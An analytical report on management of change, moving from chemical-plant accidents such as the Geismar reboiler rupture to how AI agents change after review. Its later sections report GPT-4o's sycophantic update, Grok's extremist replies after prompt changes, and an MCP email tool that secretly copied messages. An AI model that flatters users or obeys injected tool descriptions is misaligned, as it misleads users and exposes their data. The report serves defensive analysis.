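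The assumption for the pump is that its pressure cannot exceed 8 bar. A technician could test this each year, and after any work on the pump, by briefly closing the outlet valve and reading the pressure gauge. Any reading above 8 bar would mean reviewing that row of the analysis again. The technician would find 9.5 bar after the first change, while the vessel was still safe and before anyone ordered the denser solvent.

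A large plant relies on a great many assumptions, so the effort of checking them is a concern. Leveson reports that an early version of her method produced a list of 250 risks for part of NASA's management, most of which did not need continual checking. Dokas and colleagues, whose work she describes, tried a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to the safety management system. This is decent evidence that the method finds things people consider worth watching, but it does not show that the plant became safer. Leveson calls her own experience with TCAS anecdotal. The method also can't help with assumptions nobody has identified, such as a pump limit that the original team never wrote down.

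### Tracing the effects of a failed assumption

When a company learns that an assumption has failed, it has to find out which conclusions depended on it. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, set out a method for doing this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They draw the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The assumptions and other context in which the claims hold, such as an aircraft's operating limits, go beside them.

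When something changes, an engineer puts a cross on the affected item and follows the links to every claim that might depend on it. Kelly and McDermid call this the damage phase. In the recovery phase, the engineer chooses a repair, checks whether it would damage anything else, and restores the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

Their example is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The safety case claims that the system responds in less than 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety case has been accepted, engineers discover a flaw in the software tool used for the code analysis.

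The engineer puts a cross on the timing results and then on the 2.7-second claim. The 5-second claim is now weaker, but the tests still support it with 2.6 seconds to spare. The company could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid think that rerunning it is probably best. That seems right, because the slowest response in a set of tests may not be the slowest possible. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, the engineer corrects the 2.7-second claim and leaves the 5-second claim as it is. If it were 5.2 seconds, the 5-second claim would also fail, and any claims that rely on it would be in doubt.

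The method could also help a company decide whether to update or redo an analysis, though Kelly and McDermid do not propose it for this purpose. The faulty timing result affects only one branch of the argument, so repairing that branch is enough, but a change in context can undermine every claim made within that context. If most of the argument depends on a plant running below a certain temperature, and the plant now runs above it, the company might as well redo the analysis. Checking which claims a change affects is more informative than counting changes, because one change to a shared assumption can matter more than 100 changes that each affect a single claim.

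Before applying this to a HAZOP, somebody would have to record that the row about the vessel depends on the pump's impeller and the density of the liquid, because a HAZOP table usually lists its rows separately. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that even a safety case's diagram may leave out links between pieces of evidence. For example, engineers may have reused a failure rate in another calculation.

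Following every link also produces false alarms. Kelly and McDermid's method is deliberately pessimistic, and an engineer must decide which of the marked claims the change has affected. They recommend writing down the reason whenever the engineer judges a claim unaffected, which would let a later team check the decision. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a later review of the research, found that existing methods still mark more items than a change affects, and that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

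Somebody must also notice the change. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in a train cab. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption would then be false, even though the buzzer still works and no engineer has changed anything.

### Late, copied and patched analyses

A fixed interval can encourage people to wait. If an engineer notices in the second year that several rows of the analysis look doubtful, the easiest response is to leave them for the fifth-year revalidation. If errors arise evenly over the five years, they will last an average of two and a half years before a team can find them.

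Five years is only the maximum interval, and a company can reopen a hazard analysis as soon as new facts justify it, as British law requires for safety reports. Abolishing the deadline would probably lead to longer delays, because a busy manager can easily postpone a study that has no due date.

Copying is harder to prevent. A team under pressure can read through the old rows, agree that nothing much has changed and put a new date on the cover. In Chemical Processing's podcast *Revalidating Process Hazard Analysis*, the safety specialist Trish Kerin discusses how to keep revalidations from becoming tick-box exercises. She favours Delta HAZOPs, with more preparation and shorter meetings, and suggests using machine learning to find trends in plant data beforehand. Some companies copy a study from a supposedly identical unit. The IChemE Safety Centre considers this a mistake because units diverge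 once people start operating them.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many revalidations are late or copied, so it is hard to tell how serious these problems are. Revalidations done on time can still leave a hazard in place. Periodic hazard analyses at Williams' Geismar plant did not remove the danger from the added valves before the 2013 explosion. OSHA's final rule makes copying easier to detect because it requires employers to keep every analysis and update for the life of the process, not just the two latest, as OSHA first proposed. An auditor can compare successive versions, pick ten safeguards listed unchanged for 15 years and ask to see them in the plant.

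A company could correct the analysis after every change instead of waiting five years. This would have prevented the 10.5 bar error, and it is probably the most useful addition a company can make to the American rules. But constant updating can make an analysis look more complete than it is. Each correction starts from an existing row, so if the original team overlooked a hazard, there is no row to correct. After ten years of careful updates, the document would have a recent date but still omit that hazard. ICI's repeat relief review found twelve failed assumptions after a year of conscientious checks, which is a good reason to review the whole plant again occasionally.

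CCPS lists the time since the last redo as one factor to consider. The IChemE Safety Centre sets no limit on how many Delta HAZOPs a company may do in a row, as long as it goes through the selection questions each time. This is a weak protection, because the company must judge the quality of its own earlier work to answer several of the questions. A firm limit, such as a redo at every second or third revalidation, would be cruder, but companies would find it harder to justify skipping a redo.

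A redo can also lose information, because the new team may overlook something the old team knew, such as why the vessel has no relief valve. The Centre has teams check their new findings against the previous report as they go. It would also help to check the old report against the new one when the study is finished, and to have the new team explain every safeguard that appears only in the old report.

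## Accidents at plants that had change procedures, 1998–2026

A change is reviewed only if someone recognises it as one. In autumn 1998, six years after OSHA made change reviews compulsory, staff at two American plants improvised ways to empty blocked equipment and apparently did not regard this as a change. *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes the accidents that followed. It recommends that change procedures cover abnormal situations and departures from normal operation as well as new equipment.

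### A coke drum and a blocked reactor

At Equilon's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, one unit turned heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. Hot oil filled a tall steel drum, operators cooled the contents with steam and then water, and workers opened both ends of the drum to cut out the coke. On 24 November 1998 a storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full. Power returned after two hours, but restoring the steam supply took another ten. By then the oil in the inlet pipe had begun to solidify, and operators could not get steam into the drum by the normal route.

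In a similar incident in 1996, operators had put water into a partly filled drum, and a torrent of water, oil and coke came out when they opened it. An internal team recommended written procedures for emptying such drums, but nobody completed them. In 1998 the supervisor remembered the earlier incident and told the night shift to let the drum stand without adding water.

The next morning he met the operators to decide what to do, with no engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 110 °C, compared with about 430 °C for a typical full drum. The group decided it was safe to open the drum after injecting some steam through a hose. They kept the number of people nearby to a minimum and required the workers removing the bolts to wear breathing apparatus. When the bottom came off, hot vapour poured out and caught fire, killing the supervisor,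 an operator and four contract workers.

Only the material next to the wall had cooled. In a time t, cooling spreads through a material by conduction to a depth of roughly √(αt), where α is the material's thermal diffusivity. For heavy oil α is around 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. In the 37 hours (133,200 seconds) after the power cut, the depth was therefore about

√(10⁻⁷ × 133,200) ≈ 0.12 m.

The sensors could show only that the outer 12 cm or so had cooled. By the same rough calculation, half a metre of oil would take about four weeks to cool, which is consistent with CSB's conclusion that the drum needed weeks. An engineer could have done this calculation in a few minutes, but nobody asked one to. A change review would have been a reason to ask.

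About three months before the explosion of 13 October 1998 at its detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore, Condea Vista made a planned change to how it supplied a reactor with catalyst. Instead of adding aluminium chloride, the plant began making it inside the reactor from powdered aluminium and hydrogen chloride. The powder was denser than the old catalyst, and staff at first added too much of it. The mixer could not mix the contents properly, and sludge settled and blocked the outlet.

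Nitrogen and oil failed to clear the blockage, so a chemist tested a sample of the sludge. It reacted with water, giving off heat and an acidic gas. He and an engineer still recommended adding water as fast as possible, in a ratio of eight to one, so that the excess water would absorb the heat. In the laboratory the gas had escaped freely, but the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more sludge. The reactor's temperature sensor was in a stagnant pipe, so it gave a misleadingly steady reading, which reassured the two before they went home.

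Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The written instruction was one line long, and the night shift took it to mean continuous steam. The reactor exploded within minutes, injuring four people and causing about $13 million of damage.

Even a careful review of the new catalyst might not have prevented this, because the reviewers could have approved the catalyst without considering how to remove a sludge that nobody expected. Adding water was a second change and adding steam was a third. The bulletin points out that neither plant faced an emergency that required a quick decision, so there was time to review the changes.

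The CSB recommends setting safe limits for process conditions and training staff to treat significant departures from them as changes. This is sensible, but someone on shift must still decide which departures are significant. A company could rely less on judgement by setting a few fixed triggers for a review, such as opening a vessel in a way no written procedure covers or adding a substance the procedure doesn't mention. Rules like these would have required a review at both plants.

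### Geismar: valves between a vessel and its relief valve

The accident at Williams' olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, is more troubling because the company recognised that it had made a change and filled in the forms, and a later hazard analysis found the danger. A vessel still burst in June 2013, killing two people. The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) traces the hazard through 12 years of reviews.

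The plant used a distillation column to separate propylene from propane. Two heat exchangers called reboilers, A and B, heated the liquid from the bottom of the column. Hot water flowed through about 3,000 tubes inside each reboiler, and propane boiled in the steel shell around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time and there were no valves between them and the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected the reboilers too.

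The water contained oily residue that gradually fouled the tubes, and operators had to shut down the column to clean them. In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the two reboilers. The valves allowed one reboiler to run while the other was clean and on standby. But closing the valves on the propane side of the standby reboiler cut it off from the relief valve.

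The open pipe to the column had been a safeguard, although it looked like ordinary plumbing. Kletz had warned about this kind of isolation valve in 1976.

### Seven chances to find or fix the hazard

Williams shut the unit down on 4 January 2001, fitted the valves and restarted it on 20 February. It held the pre-startup safety review on 1 February but did not begin the change review until 2 March, ten days after the restart. It approved the change review on 6 April. The pre-startup review therefore could not confirm that the change review was complete. By the time anyone considered the hazards, the plant was already running with the new valves, which probably made it harder to conclude that something was wrong with them.

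For the change review, six departments answered checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", passing the form from desk to desk without meeting. The reviewers answered that the valves did not need car seals, which lock a valve open or closed so that nobody moves it without authority. They also decided that the change did not require a process hazard analysis and that the existing operating procedures were adequate. The only relevant procedure was a general one for starting any reboiler. Its diagram showed the process fluid inside the tubes, but in these reboilers it was outside them, so someone following the procedure could heat the propane before opening its way out.

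The CSB concluded that the reviewers had concentrated on records and maintenance for the new valves and had not considered how the valves would affect the rest of the process. The checklist contained a question that pointed towards the hazard, but a reviewer could answer "no" without giving a reason. If the form had included a question about which relief valve would protect each reboiler when its valves were closed, a reviewer would have had to look for one.

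The pre-startup form had 21 questions. Managers approved it even though the reviewers had left several blank, including those about whether a process hazard analysis was complete and whether the relief valves had an open path.

Williams also carried out a process hazard analysis of the area in 2001. The team considered the right scenario, in which somebody closed the reboiler valves when they should be open, but recorded only a minor process upset as the consequence. The team had noticed that the new valves were missing from the drawings and recommended a correction, so the faulty drawings do not explain its mistake.

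In 2006 the next team noted that the reboilers might not have enough relief capacity, and recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each. But the contractor who led the study believed that both reboilers ran at the same time, as they had before 2001. In that case the valve would already have been open, and locking it would have been easy. One reboiler was now on standby, however, and locking its valve open meant leaving the vessel full of propane. This was unusual enough that staff misunderstood the recommendation. The new analysis was already out of date when the team finished it, because it relied on an assumption that had been false for five years.

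Williams took more than three years to mark the recommendation complete, in January 2010. Staff had put a car seal only on the reboiler in use, whose valves had to be open anyway. The standby reboiler had neither a seal nor a relief valve of its own. Some staff may have thought it didn't need protection because they considered it out of service. Installing the seal was a change that required a change review and a pre-startup review, but Williams did neither, probably because key staff did not realise that the rules applied. A pre-startup check in the plant could have revealed the missing seal.

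In 2008, an outside engineer checking the plant's relief valves found the same hazard. She reported it and emailed a Williams project engineer, suggesting either sealing the valves open or adding protection to the reboilers. Williams created no new action because it expected the 2006 recommendation to solve the problem.

The 2011 hazard analysis team relied on the company's tracking system, which listed the 2006 action as complete. The team recorded car seals on both reboilers as a safeguard, without anyone checking the equipment. It recognised that a rupture could be severe but rated it "improbable", and recommended adding the seals to the drawing. In May 2012 the engineering records coordinator saw from the list of car seals that only the reboiler in use was supposed to have one. The records coordinator emailed this finding to the process safety coordinator and added a note to the drawing.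 Williams then marked the recommendation complete. The drawing now matched the plant but contradicted the hazard analysis, and apparently nobody compared the two.

Counting the drawing note, Williams had seven chances to find or fix the hazard. If each had an independent 50% chance of success (an invented figure), all seven would fail less than 1% of the time. But the later chances were not independent. In 2008 Williams relied on the 2006 recommendation, and in 2011 the team relied on the record that somebody had carried it out. A short visit to the reboilers to check the 2006 recommendation would have exposed the error. The regular hazard analysis did not find the problem until five years after the change, and Williams then had seven more years to fix it.

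The choice of remedy also mattered. CSB cites typical CCPS figures showing that a relief valve fails about one time in 100 and a car seal about one time in ten. A relief valve on each reboiler would also have protected the standby one, regardless of how people interpreted "standby".

### Why the reboiler burst within three minutes

Williams did maintenance on Reboiler B in February 2012, filled its shell with nitrogen and left it on standby with one closed valve on the inlet and one on the outlet. Over the next 16 months, liquid propane got into the shell. CSB could not establish whether it came through a leaking valve, a valve opened by mistake, or some other route. Large closed valves often leak a little, and these leaked no more than the industry standard allows when investigators tested them. The shell had no pressure gauge that might have alerted staff to the propane.

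On 13 June 2013, the flow of hot water through Reboiler A at a Williams plant was falling, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. He suspected fouling and thought the plant might need to switch reboilers. At 8.33 am he probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B while the valves on its propane side were still closed. Investigators could not determine why he would have done this. He died of his burns the next day. Williams had no specific procedure for the work he was doing.

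Liquid propane expands a great deal when it gets warmer. CSB's calculation gives the propane mixture a density of about 495 kg per cubic metre at 25 °C, but only about 324 at 86 °C, the temperature of the water. The same mass of liquid therefore needs about one and a half times as much space. Heating could fill the shell completely with liquid if, at the start, the fraction already full was at least

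324 / 495 ≈ 65%.

Until the shell is full, the liquid can expand into the space above it. After that, the pressure has to stretch the steel or compress the liquid to make any more room, and both take enormous force. The standard formula for the rise in pressure is, in outline,

pressure rise = temperature rise × (expansion of liquid − expansion of steel) / (compressibility of liquid + stretch of shell).

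The expansion terms are per degree, and the two terms in the denominator are the changes in volume per unit of pressure. Because the denominator terms are very small, even slight warming raises the pressure greatly. CSB calculated a theoretical pressure of about 345 bar for a shell that started full and reached the water's temperature. The table compares this with the other pressures in the case.

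| Pressure in the reboiler shell | Bar above atmospheric |
|---|---|
| Maximum allowable working pressure | 21 |
| Test pressure (with water) | 31 |
| Vapour pressure of the propane at the hot water's temperature | 34 |
| Estimated pressure at which the shell failed | 46 to 84 |
| Theoretical pressure if full of liquid | About 345 |

Propane vapour alone could have taken the shell above its rating but probably could not have burst it, so CSB attributed the failure to trapped liquid. The calculated pressure of the trapped liquid rises by an average of about 5.5 bar per degree Celsius. If the shell was full at the start, warming the propane by only about 7 °C could have raised the pressure to 46 bar, so a failure after only about three minutes is not surprising.

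When the shell cracked, the pressure on the propane suddenly fell. Propane boils at about −42 °C at atmospheric pressure, so a large part of the liquid vaporised almost at once, causing an explosion. The vapour then ignited in a huge fireball. An operator working nearby died at the scene, and 167 people reported injuries, all but three of them contractors. About 800 contractors were working on an expansion at the site. The plant did not restart for 18 months.

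Afterwards Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler, began holding change reviews as group meetings, and started checking drawings against the equipment before each hazard analysis. A meeting is probably better than passing a form from person to person, because one person's question can prompt another's. But the 2001 hazard analysis team also worked as a group and still identified only a minor upset. Checking the drawings against the equipment seems the more valuable reform, especially if the team also confirms that the safeguards in its records exist.

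### Clairton: a cleaning method without a procedure

An explosion in August 2025 at U.S. Steel's Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, was more like the 1998 accidents. *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* (Raby, 2026) describes the findings of CSB's final report, published a year after the explosion. Workers were flushing a gas valve with pressurised water before planned maintenance when the valve burst and released flammable coke oven gas. The explosion killed two workers and injured 11 other people.

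When a valve would not close fully, staff at Clairton injected steam or high-pressure water to remove residue. They had been using water this way for at least three years, although U.S. Steel had no procedure for doing it safely. The valve that burst was more than 70 years old and made of cast iron, a brittle material unsuitable for some uses with flammable substances.

The recommendations Raby reports are for written procedures and training, not for better change reviews, so Clairton is weaker evidence about change procedures than Geismar. But using pressurised water changed how people treated the valve, and the best time to review that change would have been the first time they did it. The obvious question for a reviewer was how much pressure an old cast-iron valve could withstand. After three years without a disaster, the method probably seemed safe, and there was no new proposal to trigger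 a review.

CSB member Sylvia Johnson said the workers had been performing the task incorrectly for years. This seems a little unfair to them, since U.S. Steel had no correct written procedure for it. OSHA had already found the company's written procedures, practices and training incomplete, outdated or inadequate, and fined it $118,214.

Better change reviews might not have prevented two other recent accidents, whose final CSB reports Chemical Processing summarises. At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, in 2024, contract workers opened the wrong flange and released hydrogen sulfide, which killed two people. At Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, in 2023, debris from work lights left inside a vessel punctured a safety disc. Ethylene oxide then entered relief piping that contained air, and it ignited.

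### How many accidents involve a change

*Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 79 incidents at American chemical manufacturers, drawn from CSB investigations and companies' internal records. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, paid for the study, and a member of its staff oversaw the research. Design and preventive maintenance ranked first with 6 points each, followed by safeguards with 5. Management of change was one of the 18 factors the researchers looked for, but it is not among the nine they ranked, and they do not report how many incidents it contributed to.

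This does not mean that it contributed to none. The researchers listed the five most common factors for all 79 incidents, for the 36 more severe ones and for the 24 most severe. A factor earned 1, 2 or 3 points respectively for appearing on each list. Design was on all three, so its score was

1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

A factor that came sixth every time would score zero, even if it had contributed to a dozen incidents.

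Wang and colleagues give only one figure for management of change, from OSHA's inspections. Management of change accounted for 224 of the 3,020 citations that chemical manufacturers received under the process safety standard between 2010 and August 2020, or about 7.4%. Four other parts of the standard led to more citations, with mechanical integrity first at 615. The share was similar, about 9%, in an OSHA inspection programme at refineries. But these are shares of the violations that inspectors noticed, not of accidents. Inspectors could cite a plant for a missing signature that endangered no one, and they could easily miss a hazard that every reviewer had overlooked.

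Other researchers have selected accidents differently. Bhusari, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Process safety incidents across 14 industries*, reviewed 81 incidents from around the world that involved many deaths, heavy damage or serious environmental harm. The 63 case studies in *Analysis of key contributors to process safety incidents* come from several databases, including those of CSB, CCPS and HSE. Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Reports to Insights*, coded CSB's short summaries of 81 incidents between 2020 and 2025, none of which CSB had fully investigated. *Management system failures identified in incidents* (Blair, 2004) identifies recurring problems in CSB's first few years of investigations. A Dutch government institute examined 326 incidents with hazardous substances, nearly all at sites under the Seveso rules.

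| Study | Most common factors | Result for management of change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Design, preventive maintenance, safeguards | Not among the nine ranked factors |
| Bhusari and colleagues | Safety culture, emergency preparedness, mechanical integrity | Among the six main factors in ten chemical-plant incidents |
| *Analysis of key contributors to process safety incidents* | Operating procedures (21%), hazard analysis (17%), mechanical integrity (16%) | 14% |
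| Al-Douri and colleagues | Asset integrity (main factor in 22 incidents), human factors (19) | Not among the four most frequent factors |
| Blair | Hazard review, follow-up of earlier incidents, training, mechanical integrity | Not among the examples of recurring failures |
| Dutch study | No ranking of factors, according to Wang and colleagues | No share |

France's national database of industrial accidents, kept since 1992, includes many that followed a change. One accident, in 2013, involved a tank that a chemical plant had moved from another unit 16 years earlier without a change review. The tank had a stirrer that its new use did not require. Staff locked the stirrer off in 2006, but later maintenance undid this, and somebody started it by accident. Friction slowly heated the contents until they decomposed, and people smelled the gas as far away as Paris and southern England. Cases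 like this show how an old change can cause an accident, but they don't show what share of accidents result from changes.

### Why the shares differ

Much of the difference comes from how researchers assign causes to an accident. At Geismar the change review missed a hazard, so management of change clearly contributed. But a researcher could also blame the design, because the new valves left a vessel without relief, or the hazard analyses, or the missing procedure. A study that allows several factors per accident can count Geismar under all of them, while a study that allows only one may not count it under management of change.

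Al-Douri and colleagues classed the factor that led directly to each incident as primary and any others as secondary, so a poor review from 12 years earlier is less likely to count as primary. Neither hazard analysis nor safety culture was the primary factor in any of the 81 incidents. In defining design failure, the researchers also note that later modifications often introduce unintended hazards, so some accidents that began with a change may be listed under design.

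In the study by Wang and colleagues, operating procedures were the most common factor across all 79 incidents but were not among the top five for the 24 most severe. Severe accidents may have different causes, but investigators also spend longer on them and find more, which could explain the difference. CSB discovered Williams' late change review by comparing the review's dates with plant records from 2001, and an investigator writing a short summary would be unlikely to look that far back.

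Blair notes that many of the incidents CSB investigated were at sites not covered by OSHA's process safety rule, and some were at places few people would call chemical plants. If such a site never had a change procedure, an accident there can show the danger of having none, but not how often procedures fail.

Most of these studies also draw on CSB's work, so they are not fully independent. If CSB's investigators tend to look for certain causes, several of the studies will share that bias. The 14% figure is the most direct estimate, but it represents only about nine of 63 cases, which were not a random sample. Poor control of changes probably contributes to a noticeable minority of serious accidents, but a more exact figure would be hard to defend.

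### No count of the changes that went well

These shares don't measure how much change reviews reduce risk. Suppose two companies each had 20 accidents, two of which followed a badly reviewed change. The share is 10% at both, but if one company made 10,000 changes in that time and the other made 500, a change at the second was 20 times as likely to lead to an accident. Accident reports can't show this difference because they don't cover changes that went well or dangerous changes that a reviewer stopped.

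The share can also rise when change reviews are no worse than before. If 14 of 100 accidents involve a change, and better maintenance then prevents half of the other 86, the new share is

14 / (14 + 43) ≈ 25%.

A manager who looked only at the percentage might think the reviews had worsened, although the number of accidents involving a change is the same.

To measure the benefit of change reviews, researchers would need to compare accident rates at similar sites with and without them, or before and after a company introduced them. This would be difficult because serious accidents are rare, and companies that take reviews seriously probably also maintain their equipment better. It would be easier to measure how often reviews miss something. Independent engineers could re-examine a random sample of, say, 200 approved changes from several plants and count the hazards that the original reviewers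 overlooked. ICI's repeat relief review was a rough version of this at a single plant. Companies could also record every change that a reviewer rejected or altered, and the reason, which would give some idea of what the reviews prevent.

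## How AI agents change after their review, 2025–2026

An AI agent can change without any action by the company that runs it, whereas fitting a larger impeller requires someone to enter the plant. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the organisation that runs an agent and holds its logs. A deployer often gets the model from one company, the platform from another and the tools from several more, and each supplier can alter its own part.

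| What can change | Who can change it | How the deployer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that develops it | An announcement, or a difference in the answers |
| Instructions | The deployer's staff, or the supplier of the agent software | Change records or release notes |
| Tools | Whoever maintains each tool | A notice, or a comparison with the approved version |
| Permissions | Administrators, sometimes in another department | The settings, if someone looks |
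| Platform defaults | The platform company | A notice to customers |
| Stored memory | The agent, and the software that saves or trims its notes | Reading the notes |
| Data | Anyone who can write where the agent reads | Often only the agent's behaviour |
| Other agents | Their deployers, and the agents themselves through shared work | Reading the shared work |

Some of these changes leave no obvious sign. Zhao and colleagues mention that a supplier might change a model without changing its name, and note that even how the supplier's computers group requests can affect the output.

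### A model update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT is mainly a chatbot, but an agent with such a model might carry out a bad plan because its user seemed keen on it.

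In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

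An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w, the weight given to user ratings, exceeds 0.375. A change that sets w to 0.2 looks safe because the frank answer still leads by 0.72 to 0.58. A second change of the same size looks equally safe if engineers test it alone, but the two together raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer then leads by 0.66 to 0.64. In the same way, the two small changes to the pump and its solvent together took the pressure past 10 bar.

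Unlike the pump's reviewers, OpenAI also tested the combination. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. But none of the evaluations used in its launch decision specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later described as wrong.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a business that relied on ChatGPT had little except the strange answers to prompt a new review. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let concerns about behaviour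 block a launch.

### New instructions for the same model

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It is one of the easiest parts of an agent to change because a developer can edit it without retraining the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X. At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. Grok then began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, admits that somebody circumvented it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls. The company promised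 to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok received bad instructions again, this time through code upstream of the chatbot. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI updated that code and brought back discarded instructions to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering and to reply in an engaging, human way. Grok began echoing extremist views from those posts, and it produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The code was live for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

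The July failure also depended on data from users' posts. Grok had always read these posts, but the restored instructions gave them much more influence over its replies. A reviewer's assumption that a hostile post could not change Grok's behaviour might have become false between 6 July and 8 July.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the 4 July weekend the company had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI reports that it ran experiments to identify the lines responsible, which is a sensible method, but with two changes a few days apart, outsiders cannot easily separate their effects. Either way, publishing a prompt protects people only if the published text is everything the model receives. Somebody has to compare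 it with the running system, just as somebody at Geismar needed to compare the drawings and records with the reboilers.

The instructions, settings and software around a model can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents.

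| Change | When it was live | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from a session after an hour idle | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made its choices |
| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

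Anthropic told users about the first change through a message in the product, but most of them kept the new default even after complaints led the company to make the setting more visible. The second change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Its bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Several weeks of testing also found no problem with the word limits. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time.

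Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface had none of these problems. A deployer who had built an agent with the kit and checked only whether the model had changed would have found no change. Anthropic reports poorer work, not accidents, but the second bug could plausibly affect safety because an agent that no longer has its reason for leaving a file alone might delete it an hour later.

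### How a tool can change after a user approves it

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program called a server offers one or more tools, and the client, which is the program running the agent, connects to it. The usual sequence is:

1. The user approves the server.
2. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
3. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the inputs that the tool accepts.
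4. The client gives this text to the model, which uses it to choose a tool.
5. The client sends the model's request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

The client can repeat steps 2 and 3 later, and the new list may differ from the old one. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the protocol has no way to require a new approval when this happens. The model treats descriptions as instructions, so a new sentence in a description can change what the agent does even if the tool works as before.

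A client could itself ask the user to approve a changed tool again, but *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats published in March, states that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. *ETDI* (2025) describes clients that recognise a tool by its name or identifier and may ask for approval when a user first encounters it. These clients might therefore not ask again if a tool changes but keeps its name.

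The July 2026 version of the protocol gives clients better ways to keep their tool lists up to date. A client can receive a notice when a list changes, but it has to opt in (Model Context Protocol change list, 2026). Each list also comes with a freshness period. Under the accepted Model Context Protocol proposal, this period is an estimate, and a server may change its list before the period ends. If the period is an hour and the server changes a tool after five minutes, a client that receives no notices could use the old definition for another 55 minutes.

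Neither feature requires anyone to approve the new list. The code editor Zed, for example, automatically reloads a server's tools when it receives a notice that the list has changed, so users do not have to restart the server (Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*). Such a notice would trigger a review only if it also reached a person who knew the assumptions behind the original review.

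In a harmful case from September 2025, an update to a server called postmark-mcp may have left the tool's definition unchanged. The server let agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service, but Postmark had not published it. Its developer had copied the company's code and released it under the same name. Koi Security, which discovered the problem, found that 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a copy of every email.

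The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. The developer soon deleted it from the public library, but this did not remove copies already installed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* quotes an estimate that 300 organisations were affected, based on about 20% of 15,000 users actively using the server. This estimate is rough at best, because 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, while 300 is 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads.

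The update caused this harm, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong even after reading every line of the previous version. Checking who published the package might have led the reviewer to reject it at the start.

### How often tools change, and what a deployer can check

Most changes to tools are ordinary maintenance. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed or replaced another 22.1%. They also tested 1,869 sets of remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

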